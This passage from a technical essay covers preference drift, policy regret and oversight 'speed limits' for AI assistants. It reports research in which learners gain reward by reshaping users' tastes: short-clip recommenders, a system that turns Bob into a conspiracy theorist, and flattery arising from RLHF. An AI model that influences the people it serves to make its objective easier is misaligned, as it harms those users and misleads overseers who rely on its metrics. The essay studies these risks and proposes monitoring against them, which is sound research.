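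In a conversation, the pair of answers the assistant shows can also affect the user's next request. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies this case with Borda scores and preferences that can change arbitrarily between conversations. It shows that the best possible regret still grows as T^(2/3). When changes are arbitrary, this rate is possible only if regret is measured against a fixed comparator. The effect of each pair on what comes next multiplies the regret by the cube root of the number of turns in a conversation, about 2.7 for 20 turns.

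## What if the system itself changes the preferences it follows?

All the bounds so far leave out the possibility that the assistant changes what its users want. If it always gives brief answers, people may get used to them and stop asking for longer ones. In the game that Besbes and colleagues define, nature fixes the whole sequence of losses, so shipping a different version would not have changed anybody's tastes. More recent work on preferences has a similar omission. The regret bound of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy assumes a cap on the total change in users' preferences, regardless of how much of that change the recommender causes.

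Some theorists let the losses depend on the learner's past actions, but ordinary regret still compares actions on the losses that actually arose. Suppose that shipping the brief version in January makes users so impatient that every version loses 1 from February on. The learner adds no regret after January, because the alternative it is compared with faces the same impatient users. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that a learner can therefore keep its regret low by raising the losses of the actions it is compared with.

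### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, *policy regret*, in which the comparator faces the losses that its own actions would have caused:

policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The loss in round t now depends on every action up to that round. The second sum uses the reactions users would have had if the learner had shipped version y from the start.

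No learner can keep policy regret sublinear on every problem. To prove this, Arora and colleagues let the first action fix all later losses. Suppose a learner chooses the brief version first with probability p. Every version has a loss of 0 in the first round. If the learner chose the brief version, every version has a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise, the losses stay at 0. The learner's expected policy regret over T rounds is p(T − 1). With two versions, the learner must choose one of them first with probability at least ½. Attaching the penalty to that version makes the expected policy regret at least about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero, and the losses change at most once, by 1 point.

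Sublinear rates return if the effect of each action wears off. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. The learner can then ship each version for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and treat the average loss over the batch as a single reading. Only the first m rounds of each batch still reflect the previous version. If the underlying algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret against the best fixed action is at most

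τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For R(J) = √J, T = 10,000 and m = 5, batches of 100 rounds give a bound of 1,000 + 500 + 100 = 1,600. The best batch length grows as T^(1/3), and with that length the bound grows as T^(2/3).

People may remember for much longer than five rounds. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings barely moved for scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale anyway, and the persuasive chatbot always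 pushed in that direction, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation.

If a system releases a new version every five hours, two weeks is about 67 rounds. With m = 67, the bound is above 4,000 out of a possible 10,000 points even with the best batch length. If an effect never fades, the bound gives no guarantee.

A learner may have to follow a changing goal while its past actions still affect its losses. In *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2021) measure policy regret against a comparator that may change every round. With full information, convex losses and a fixed memory length, their algorithm achieves the standard rate of √(T(1+P)), where T is the number of rounds and P is the comparator's path length. The fixed memory length matters more here than knowledge of users. *Diversified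 Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022) studies a recommender whose past suggestions shape what a user chooses next. It proves that regret against some natural comparators must grow in proportion to T, even if the recommender knows exactly how the user's preferences respond.

### Making tastes easier to follow

Policy regret accounts for the reactions that other actions would have produced. But it still scores each action by the preferences people end up with, so a system can score well by changing those preferences.

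Suppose a video service chooses what share of its recommendations are long videos. Each week a coin toss decides whether users want 30% or 70%, and the loss is the distance between the share shown and the share wanted. Showing 50% loses 0.2 every week and leaves users' tastes as they are. No recommender can do better on average without changing those tastes.

Now suppose that each week of showing only short clips shrinks the share of long videos that users want by 1% of its current value. After 300 weeks they want about 1.5% or 3.4%, depending on the toss. Over 1,000 weeks, the two strategies compare as follows:

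| Measure | Balanced mix | Only short clips |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | 200 | 50 |
| Path length of users' favourite share | 200 | 20 |
| Variation in the losses | 200 | 20 |
| Loss judged by the tastes users would otherwise have had | 200 | 500 |

The short-clip recommender has a quarter of the regret and a tenth of the drift, but it serves users' original tastes much worse. It also does better on policy regret, since the balanced recommender loses 150 points more than it would have lost by showing only clips. Drift fell because the recommender influenced users' tastes, so a developer would be wrong to take the fall as a sign that the goal had become safe to follow. Tastes can also be steady without any such influence, so low drift doesn't prove influence, but it isn't evidence of safety until somebody has ruled influence out.

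In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call a model *performatively stable* if it looks optimal on the data it gives rise to. Such a model needs no retraining. The short-clip recommender approaches this state as its users stop wanting anything but short clips.

A system can change the preferences it follows without being instructed to influence people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The intended answer is to guess 0 for each. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number removes the randomness from the first number in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and lowers it by the first number's full variance in the next round.

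Ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this, but the result changed when the researchers trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. Developers do something similar when they drop versions that score badly and build on those that score well. In a simulated recommender, the same selection method made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further. Influencing users' preferences can therefore raise measured drift while the influence is under way, even if it lowers drift later.

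### Whose preferences count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, to make the choice between a person's old and new preferences explicit. A DR-MDP adds a set of possible "cognitive states" θ to an ordinary Markov decision process. These states cover anything that affects how a person rates the system, including beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the system can change the person judging it.

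In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Over ten rounds of conspiracy theories, Bob's ratings at the time add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The total is −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his new ones. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that leaves him alone has a policy regret of 800.

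No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and the paper compares eight ways to choose between them. The third column below gives the best policy when Bob starts in his original state.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds in each round | Influence | Can reward changing people |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Influence | Ignores earlier objections |
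| Initial reward | Those he holds at the start | Leave alone | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Those he holds in each round, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those he holds now, ignoring later rounds | Leave alone | Can still favour clickbait |
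| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All reachable sets, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leave alone | May allow only inaction |

Recommenders trained on long-run engagement come closest to the first objective. RLHF comes closest to the second, because the answers people compare may already have influenced their judgment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbot flattery can arise this way. Both matches are approximate, but they show how a developer could reward influence without intending to.

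Changing how far ahead the system plans isn't a reliable fix. Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob isn't worthwhile with one or two rounds, but it is with three or more. Clickbait, by contrast, raises engagement immediately but reduces users' trust later, so only a system with a short horizon prefers it.

A system that follows a person's initial preferences can also end up influencing that person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though this scores −10 per round under the preferences he has by then.

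### Penalising influence

One response is to penalize the system for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained simulated recommenders that also had to score well by users' initial tastes and by the tastes those users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
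|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. The simulated users were built to be manipulable, with some tastes that made their choices more predictable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real recommenders shift preferences.

A real developer can't observe users' tastes directly and would have to estimate them with a model. In the 2022 simulations, recommenders trained on such a model were still ranked correctly, but the estimates were least accurate where accuracy mattered most. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.17, more than double the true value of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was close, at 15.15 against a true value of 15.52.

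Another approach is to hide the benefits of influence from the learner. Krueger and colleagues rotated learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated recommender.

### Finding a baseline without influence

Any penalty for changing people's preferences needs an estimate of what they would have wanted without the system. Ordinary drift detectors can't provide one, because they show that the data have changed but not why. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore use an experiment in which they replace the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverse the pattern at intervals and check whether the data follow. A developer could similarly give one group of users brief answers for a month and thorough ones the next, whatever they asked for, and see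 whether their tastes changed to match.

Users in such a test get worse answers on purpose. Detection also weakened as the ordinary model handled more of the cases, and the test gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no self-caused drift.

Comparing versions of an assistant with each other can miss the influence they share. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, over successive sessions. Measuring how much of this the chatbots caused would require a group without a chatbot.

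In a 28-day trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) randomly assigned 981 ChatGPT users to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended group, but went from 20.2% to 19.0% in the non-personal group. Across all groups, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

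Because the topics were random, the difference between groups is good evidence that the conversations changed preferences. A developer looking only at the overall figures would see users asking for more personal conversation and might train the next version to provide it. But Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and didn't track whom people actually turned to.

Even a well-measured baseline may be a poor guide. *Constructive Alignment* notes that, without intervention, some people's preferences develop under addiction or discrimination. It also notes that it may be fairer to compare a teaching system with a human tutor than with no intervention.

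### Allowing some influence

Teaching and therapy are supposed to change people, so a ban on all influence would rule out useful systems. ParetoUD allows influence that is acceptable under every reachable set of preferences, but *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. The paper instead proposes a budget that caps the distance between people's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, both in each round and summed over all rounds.

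In the video example, with the balanced mix as the baseline, capping the distance in any round at 0.05 would stop the short-clip recommender after ten weeks. But the measure compares only averages. If a recommender instead moved users' tastes from 30% or 70% towards 50%, the average would stay at 50%, and the measured influence would be zero however uniform users became. Comparing the whole spread of tastes would detect this, but would need much more data.

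The proposal also requires people to endorse the outcome according to the preferences they end up with. Bob the conspiracy theorist would do so. A further rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate would protect Bob, but not the video service's users, who can lose their taste for long videos without coming to believe anything false.

The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, Bob could be a child who hates piano practice but, after enough of it, is glad he was made to play.

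## How fast do human preferences change, and can trained models keep up?

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, but lasting changes of mind are much rarer. On most social questions, only a small share of adults permanently change their views in any year, although public opinion can jump by tens of percentage points within months. Trained models can track some of these changes if they give recent data more weight, but most tests of this use preference changes designed by the experimenters.

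### Asking the same question again

In *Moral Change or Noise*, participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each description contained eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The researchers planned five sessions of 60 pairs each. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took just over eight days. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

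When participants saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they went against their own most frequent choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

The researchers also fitted a decision model to each participant's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Among the 153 participants whose answers and models were both unstable, the cumulative change in the weights on the eight facts grew with every session. But this measure sums the squared differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow. Weights estimated from 60 inconsistent answers would differ between sessions even if the person's preferences stayed the same. A developer who estimates path length from noisy ratings has the same problem, because every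 noisy estimate makes the path look longer.

A small neural network trained on each participant's answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group than for the 147 participants who were stable on both measures. This gap is weak evidence of drift, since inconsistent answers are hard to predict whether or not preferences change.

The growth of errors over time is better evidence. When the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, the error rate for the unstable group rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. In the paper's regression, each tenfold increase in the number of questions since the first session added about 3 percentage points to the error rate. Random error at a constant rate would not cause this rise, so the way people answered probably changed, though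 fatigue could be the reason. Participants with steady answers relied on fewer of the facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired.

### Noise or drift?

Suppose a user prefers either brief or thorough answers, and reports the wrong one with probability e. Each day, the true preference switches with probability c. Two reports disagree if an odd number of errors and switches separates them, so for reports k days apart the probability of disagreement is

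½ × [1 − (1 − 2e)² × (1 − 2c)^k].

If the preference never switches, this equals 2e(1 − e) for any gap. If the user never makes an error, this starts at zero and grows with the gap. The table uses an error rate of 10% and a 1% chance of switching each day.

| Gap between answers | Only errors | Only real change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| 2 days | 18% | 2% | 19% |
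| 8 days | 18% | 7% | 23% |
| 30 days | 18% | 23% | 33% |

A developer who only compares answers given a month apart would find it hard to tell error from a real change in preferences. Repeating questions within a session shows how often answers differ because of error, and the increase in differences over longer gaps shows how much preferences have changed. *Moral Change or Noise* repeated questions both within a session and over longer gaps, but its range of 6% to 20% combines the two, so it isn't a drift rate.

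The distinction matters because a learner that mistakes noise for drift will shorten its memory and throw away data that it needs.

Rising disagreement doesn't prove lasting change either. If moods last for a day, people's judgments will agree more within a session than across days, but the disagreement will stop growing after a day or two. People may also judge an answer differently once they learn how it turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given right after an interaction may put too much weight on surface qualities and too little on outcomes. A user might like a confident medical answer at first and mark it down after seeing a doctor, even though they wanted accurate advice both times.

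### Lasting change over years

Asking people the same question a third time helps to show whether a change in their answer lasts. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyses 183 questions that the US General Social Survey put to the same adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. People who have changed their minds for good should stick to their second answer, while people who fluctuate around a settled view should be as likely to return to their first answer as to repeat their second.

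One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all of them had only been fluctuating, about 129 would have kept the new answer in the third round, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

This is probably an undercount, because people who changed permanently don't belong to the group that splits evenly. If x people changed permanently, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37. That is 1.6% of the sample over two years, or about 0.8% a year.

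Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and that no question exceeded 5%. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions. Doubling the two-year figures for the reason above, then halving them to get yearly rates, gives roughly under 1% a year for most questions and at most 5% for any.

Longer studies also find much more fluctuation than lasting change. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examine 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. Lasting change typically accounts for 3% to 8% of the variance in answers, while fluctuation and measurement error account for 22% to 37%. Most of the rest comes from stable differences between people. The method fits a straight line to each person's answers, so it counts part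 of any sudden change as fluctuation. Edelmann and colleagues also cite Lersch's earlier finding that people moved by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

These are rates for individuals, and they matter most to an assistant that adapts to each user separately. An assistant with one version for everybody has to track the population's views, which can change at a different rate. Individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. But the population's views can also change without anybody changing their mind, as younger people replace older ones. An assistant's users can turn over much faster than a country's citizens. Kiley and Vaisey's test can't detect a shift that everyone shares, because the constant term in their equation absorbs it.

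### When opinion moves quickly

Attitudes toward gay rights were an exception to the slow pace. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on all six of their questions about the subject. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, calls the pace of change on same-sex marriage an outlier among generally stable American attitudes. Support rose from about 12% in 1988 to 59% in 2016, or 1.7 percentage points a year. Younger people moved furthest, but *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2019) notes that every generation became more accepting, so the rise can't be explained only by younger people replacing older ones.

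Finnish opinion on joining NATO changed much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Support was 28% in January 2022, 53% in February, 62% in March and 76% in May, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Finland and Sweden’s Move to NATO*. Haavisto's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022) reports a similar 60% in March, up 34 points since the previous autumn. These were separate polls, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds for good.

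Support had never been above 30% in the previous 30 years. A limit on how fast Finnish opinion could move, based on those years, would have been badly wrong within a month. A learner that must avoid every violation depends on such a limit.

### Rising standards for AI

Users' judgments of AI systems can also change quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, an unchanged assistant starting at the average of 17.1% would have exceeded 20% in less than two months, breaking any promise by its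 developer to keep the share below that level.

The rise was similar when Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same internet address over time, so it didn't come only from new voters. Controlling for prompt type and difficulty barely reduced it. Voters' standards probably rose as they got used to better models, although the data can't separate this from other influences that grew over the same months.

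People's choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A learner trained only on which answer won would not have detected this drift, but one trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have.

Overall ratings hid the drift too. The share of "both are bad" votes across the site rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because new models improved about as fast as standards rose. Chen and colleagues could measure the drift only because some models never changed. For 18 of these models, subtracting the monthly changes seen on other fixed pairs cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by still showing users a few answers from old versions. But if users now need better answers, the learner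 should follow the rise in standards instead of removing it from the data.

### Giving old preferences less weight

Ordinary preference training gives a rating from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, *non-stationary direct preference optimisation* (NS-DPO). It is a version of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without first fitting a separate preference model.

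NS-DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model but lets each answer's score r change over time. The probability that people prefer answer a to answer b for prompt x at time t is

logistic(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)),

where the logistic function turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The aim is to learn the scores at the present time, T. NS-DPO therefore multiplies the training loss for a pair from time t by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair's weight halves about every 14 steps.

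Suppose the data cover 100 steps and all preferences reverse at step 81. Only 20% of the pairs then reflect current preferences, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, which is enough to make the model favour the new preferences.

Son and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret, which here means the expected reward the model misses at time T, not a sum over all rounds. For a simplified language model whose choices depend on a weighted sum of d features, it is of order

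d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4),

up to logarithms. Here n is the number of training pairs, and B is a known limit on the total distance that the best weights move. For a fixed B, halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences don't change.

The theorem assumes that n grows in proportion to the number of time steps. If drift continues at a steady rate, B also grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets larger with more data. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n. It is probably too loose for steady drift, since a learner with a fixed memory length can keep its error constant when estimating a single drifting share.

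In theory, the recommended discount is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the total distance that d weights move over T steps. In the paper's simulation, eight weights move a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, so γ is about 0.94. The exact value mattered little there, since NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

Son and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, on three datasets. They introduced all the drift themselves.

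| Data | Drift the experimenters introduced | Accuracy on current preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual shift from US opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | NS-DPO above 60%, methods that ignore time around 55% |
| UltraFeedback, a set of prompts and answers | Sudden switch from one automatic judge to another | NS-DPO above 50% even if every preference reversed |
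| Helpful–Harmless, a set of conversations | Gradual shift from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO over 10 points ahead of DPO |

NS-DPO's lead over methods that ignore time reached about 20 points when most preferences reversed suddenly and close to the present. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO's performance. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

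These results show that discounting helps, but an accuracy just above 60% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the Helpful–Harmless tests, Son and colleagues also used the known time of the switch to set the discount. By their formula, γ is 0.91 for a switch at step 51 of 100 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer who doesn't know when preferences changed can't tune the discount this way. The model also stops learning once training ends, so it falls behind again if preferences keep changing.

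### Tests on real users' histories

Recent tests of models that update during use often rely on designed drift too. *PREFER* (2026) gradually shifts a simulated user's interest from one aspect of product reviews to another. Both versions of its learner lagged behind the change because feedback arrived only after each interaction. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better because it was less likely to get stuck on the old interest. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates six months of conversations in which life events change a user's preferences. It then offers the old preference as a wrong answer, to detect models that have failed to update.

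*WASP* (2026) comes closer to natural change by adapting language models to real users' histories of Amazon reviews or abstracts. A user's texts become less similar the further apart in time they are. But people whose tastes stay the same may still write differently because they have bought a different product or taken up a new topic. To test directly whether a model can revise an outdated preference, *WASP* uses constructed histories of film ratings, in which later ratings reverse some of a user's earlier preferences, confirm others and leave the rest alone.

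There is little evidence on how well models follow natural changes in taste. Chen and colleagues measure real drift, but their models don't learn from it. *WASP* studies models that learn from real histories, but it is unclear how much of the change in those histories reflects changing preferences.

### Written rules change in steps

A developer's written rules usually stay the same for months and then change in a single day. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 and retired much of the detailed style guidance at once. An average drift rate describes such a change poorly because nearly all of a year's change may fall on one date.

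Changes to written rules are easier to follow in one respect, because the developer knows the date and the new text and doesn't have to infer them from noisy ratings. Gradually discounting old examples is then a poor choice. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step and a long history, examples labelled under the old rules would carry more than half of the total weight until 14 steps after the change. The developer can instead relabel or discard the affected examples on the day the new rules take effect, and keep the rest.

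People can change how they apply a rule even when its text stays the same. The reorganised Model Spec relies more on judgment guided by broad values such as care and human agency. Two raters, or the same rater a year apart, could disagree about what "care" requires in a medical conversation. To measure this, the developer could ask raters to relabel the same conversations at regular intervals, and repeat some within a single session to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

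## Can overseers turn these bounds into a speed limit?

A developer can calculate a speed limit for a single measured quantity that drifts steadily. The result doesn't cover sudden jumps, rare disasters or faults in the measurement, and it doesn't show whether the assistant should follow the change.

### A worked case

Suppose the developer promises that users will reject at most 20% of the assistant's answers, and designs each new version for a 15% rejection rate. The inputs below are hypothetical except for the drift, which is the rate at which "both are bad" votes rose for unchanged models on Chatbot Arena. Users cast those votes on pairs of answers, so they are only a rough guide to how users would rate single answers.

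| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Safety margin, m | 5 percentage points |
| Ratings per month, n | 2,000, from randomly chosen users |
| Standard deviation of one rating, σ | 0.4, as when 20% of users reject |
| Allowance for noise | 3 standard errors |
| Delay, D | 2 months (one for review, one in use) |
| Expected drift | 1.71 points a month |

If the developer averages the last w ratings, they are w/(2n) months old on average when review begins. Another D months pass before the next version replaces the one under review. If users' standards rise so that the rejection rate of an unchanged version grows by v a month, the margin is large enough when

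3σ/√w + v × (w/(2n) + D) ≤ m.

The largest v that satisfies this is 1.03 points a month, with a window of about 3,750 ratings. At that speed, noise accounts for 1.96 of the five points, the age of the ratings for 0.97 and the delay for 2.07. The expected drift is faster, at 1.71 points a month, so the developer can't make this promise with the intended confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how versions compare and can always build one that users would currently reject only 15% of the time. As users' standards rise, the developer has to build a better assistant every month to keep the rejection rate at 15%.

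More feedback raises the tolerable rate of drift, but delay caps it. Without any delay, the limit would be about 0.0026 points per rating, which is 5.1 points a month with 2,000 monthly ratings and 51 with 20,000. With a two-month delay, even unlimited ratings can't raise the limit above m/D, or 2.5 points a month.

### Which input matters most?

The table changes one input at a time and gives the resulting speed limit in points a month. The last column shows how far that input alone would have to change to allow a drift of 1.71.

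| Input | Limit if halved | Limit if doubled | Value needed for 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (5 points) | 0.29 | 2.93 | 6.9 points |
| Delay (2 months) | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.9 months |
| Noise allowance (3 standard errors) | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.9 standard errors |
| Ratings (2,000 a month) | 0.80 | 1.26 | 21,000 a month |

The margin has the largest effect, but increasing it requires a version that users reject even less often, and that version may not exist. Cutting the noise allowance to 0.9 standard errors would leave an 18% chance that noise alone exceeds it. Collecting more ratings has the weakest effect here, although it may be the cheapest change.

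Doubling the ratings and halving the delay makes everything happen twice as fast, so the limit doubles to 2.07. That covers the expected drift with about a fifth to spare. The formula doesn't account for the faults that a hurried review may miss.

Careless ratings can also look like drift. Suppose that 6% of the assistant's ratings were slips, the lowest rate of inconsistency in *Moral Change or Noise*. A true rejection rate of 15% would then be measured as 19.2%, because satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied ones and so make more of the slips. A developer who knows the slip rate can correct for it. But if that rate rose unnoticed from 6% to 8%, the measured rejection rate would rise by 1.4 points, which would look like most of a month's drift.

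### What to do with the number

Drift takes time to measure, so a measured drift close to the limit may come too late as a warning. If the developer collects 2,000 ratings a month of one unchanged version, the difference between two consecutive months has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a drift of 1.71 points a month is hard to distinguish from none. Fitting a straight line to six monthly averages reduces the standard error to about 0.2 points a month, which is precise enough, but in those six months the goal would have moved twice the margin. The developer should therefore start rating a fixed version long before trouble appears, and act while the measured drift is still well below the limit.

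Overseers can use the same arithmetic to work out when to collect feedback again. After the allowance for noise, an estimate from 3,750 ratings leaves about three points for drift. At 1.71 points a month, drift uses these up 1.8 months after the middle of the collection period. The worked case's schedule uses each estimate for 2.9 months, so the promise is unsupported for more than a month.

Freezing the assistant doesn't stop users' standards from rising. A frozen version that starts at exactly 15% reaches the limit in just under three months. A short freeze still makes sense if overseers have reason to doubt the ratings, for example because the assistant may be changing what its users want.

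A fallback has to start before the measured rate reaches 20%. Suppose the developer watches the latest 2,000 ratings and can return to a more cautious version within a week. The developer has to allow 2.7 points for noise and 1.3 for drift during the measurement and the rollback, so the fallback has to start at about 16%. That is only one point above the 15% target, so even if the true rate is still on target, each check has about a one-in-eight chance of triggering the fallback. If that is too many false alarms, the developer needs more ratings or a larger margin.

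A cap on updates can itself break the promise. Suppose the company lets updates reduce the rejection rate by at most one point a month, to keep the assistant predictable. Users' standards rise by 1.71 points a month, so the assistant falls behind by 0.71 points a month and uses up its margin in seven months. Perfect information wouldn't help, as with the capped learner that Patel studied. Anyone who sets a cap should compare it with the total change that users' standards are likely to require.

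### How far can overseers trust it?

The constants in the general theorems are a poor basis for a speed limit. For a drifting yes-or-no rule, the speeds that the theory guaranteed and those it ruled out differed by a factor of almost a million. The worked case avoids this problem because the error of an average of random ratings is well understood. But it covers only measuring one percentage, and finding a good version among many is harder. Simulations can sometimes help with that harder task, as they did for caps on movement, where the simulated threshold was within about a factor of eight of the proved one.

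The worked case also assumes the worst pattern of steady drift, in which standards rise every month. If they rise and fall, much of the lag cancels out, and the assistant may stay within its limit at a higher speed. Exceeding the speed limit therefore removes the developer's assurance but doesn't mean the assistant will fail. An overseer may still want to plan for the worst pattern when a violation would do serious harm. Lower bounds have a narrower use: showing that a promise is impossible to keep. If a company says its assistant will never break a rule, an overseer can check whether the rule can change by more than the safety margin before the company finds out.

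Most of the regret theorems don't apply to large neural networks, because the losses of these networks aren't convex. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* points out that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train them, has a regret bound for convex losses, but that theorists usually can't prove much for neural networks. Overseers can still measure a rejection rate, since that needs only random sampling, whatever kind of model produced the answers. Retraining has no such guarantee. It may fail to produce the 15% version, or it may change some other behaviour, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did. Each release could therefore be a jump, and the developer has to test it as one. The speed limit still applies to monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee that training will keep up.

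A speed limit can also fail because the developer measures the wrong thing. Flattery, for example, might lower the rejection rate while the advice gets worse. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants, sycophancy makes it harder for users to notice that the assistant's picture of their values is out of date, so they keep relying on it. If the developer knows that ratings may understate the true problem by up to two points, the usable margin shrinks from five points to three, and the speed limit falls from 1.03 to 0.42 points a month. But if the size of the error is unknown, the developer can't correct the limit this way, and more ratings of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The developer needs different evidence, such as expert audits or data on what happened to people who followed the advice.

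Past drift also doesn't reliably predict future drift. Finnish support for joining NATO rose by 25 points in a month after decades below 30%, and a similar jump would exceed any margin in the worked case. When Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden change in the social environment, users whose assistants had little influence on them adapted quickly, while those under strong influence remained badly adapted. These users also kept using their assistants because the assistants still matched their outdated values, so high usage was not evidence that users had adapted.

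A developer can't prevent violations after a jump like this, but can shorten them. If the rejection rate rises by ten percentage points, about 144 new ratings are enough to detect the change at three standard errors. At 2,000 ratings a month, collecting them takes about two days. A fast alarm and a tested fallback could then limit the violation to little more than a week, instead of the two months an ordinary update takes.

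### A separate guarantee against catastrophe

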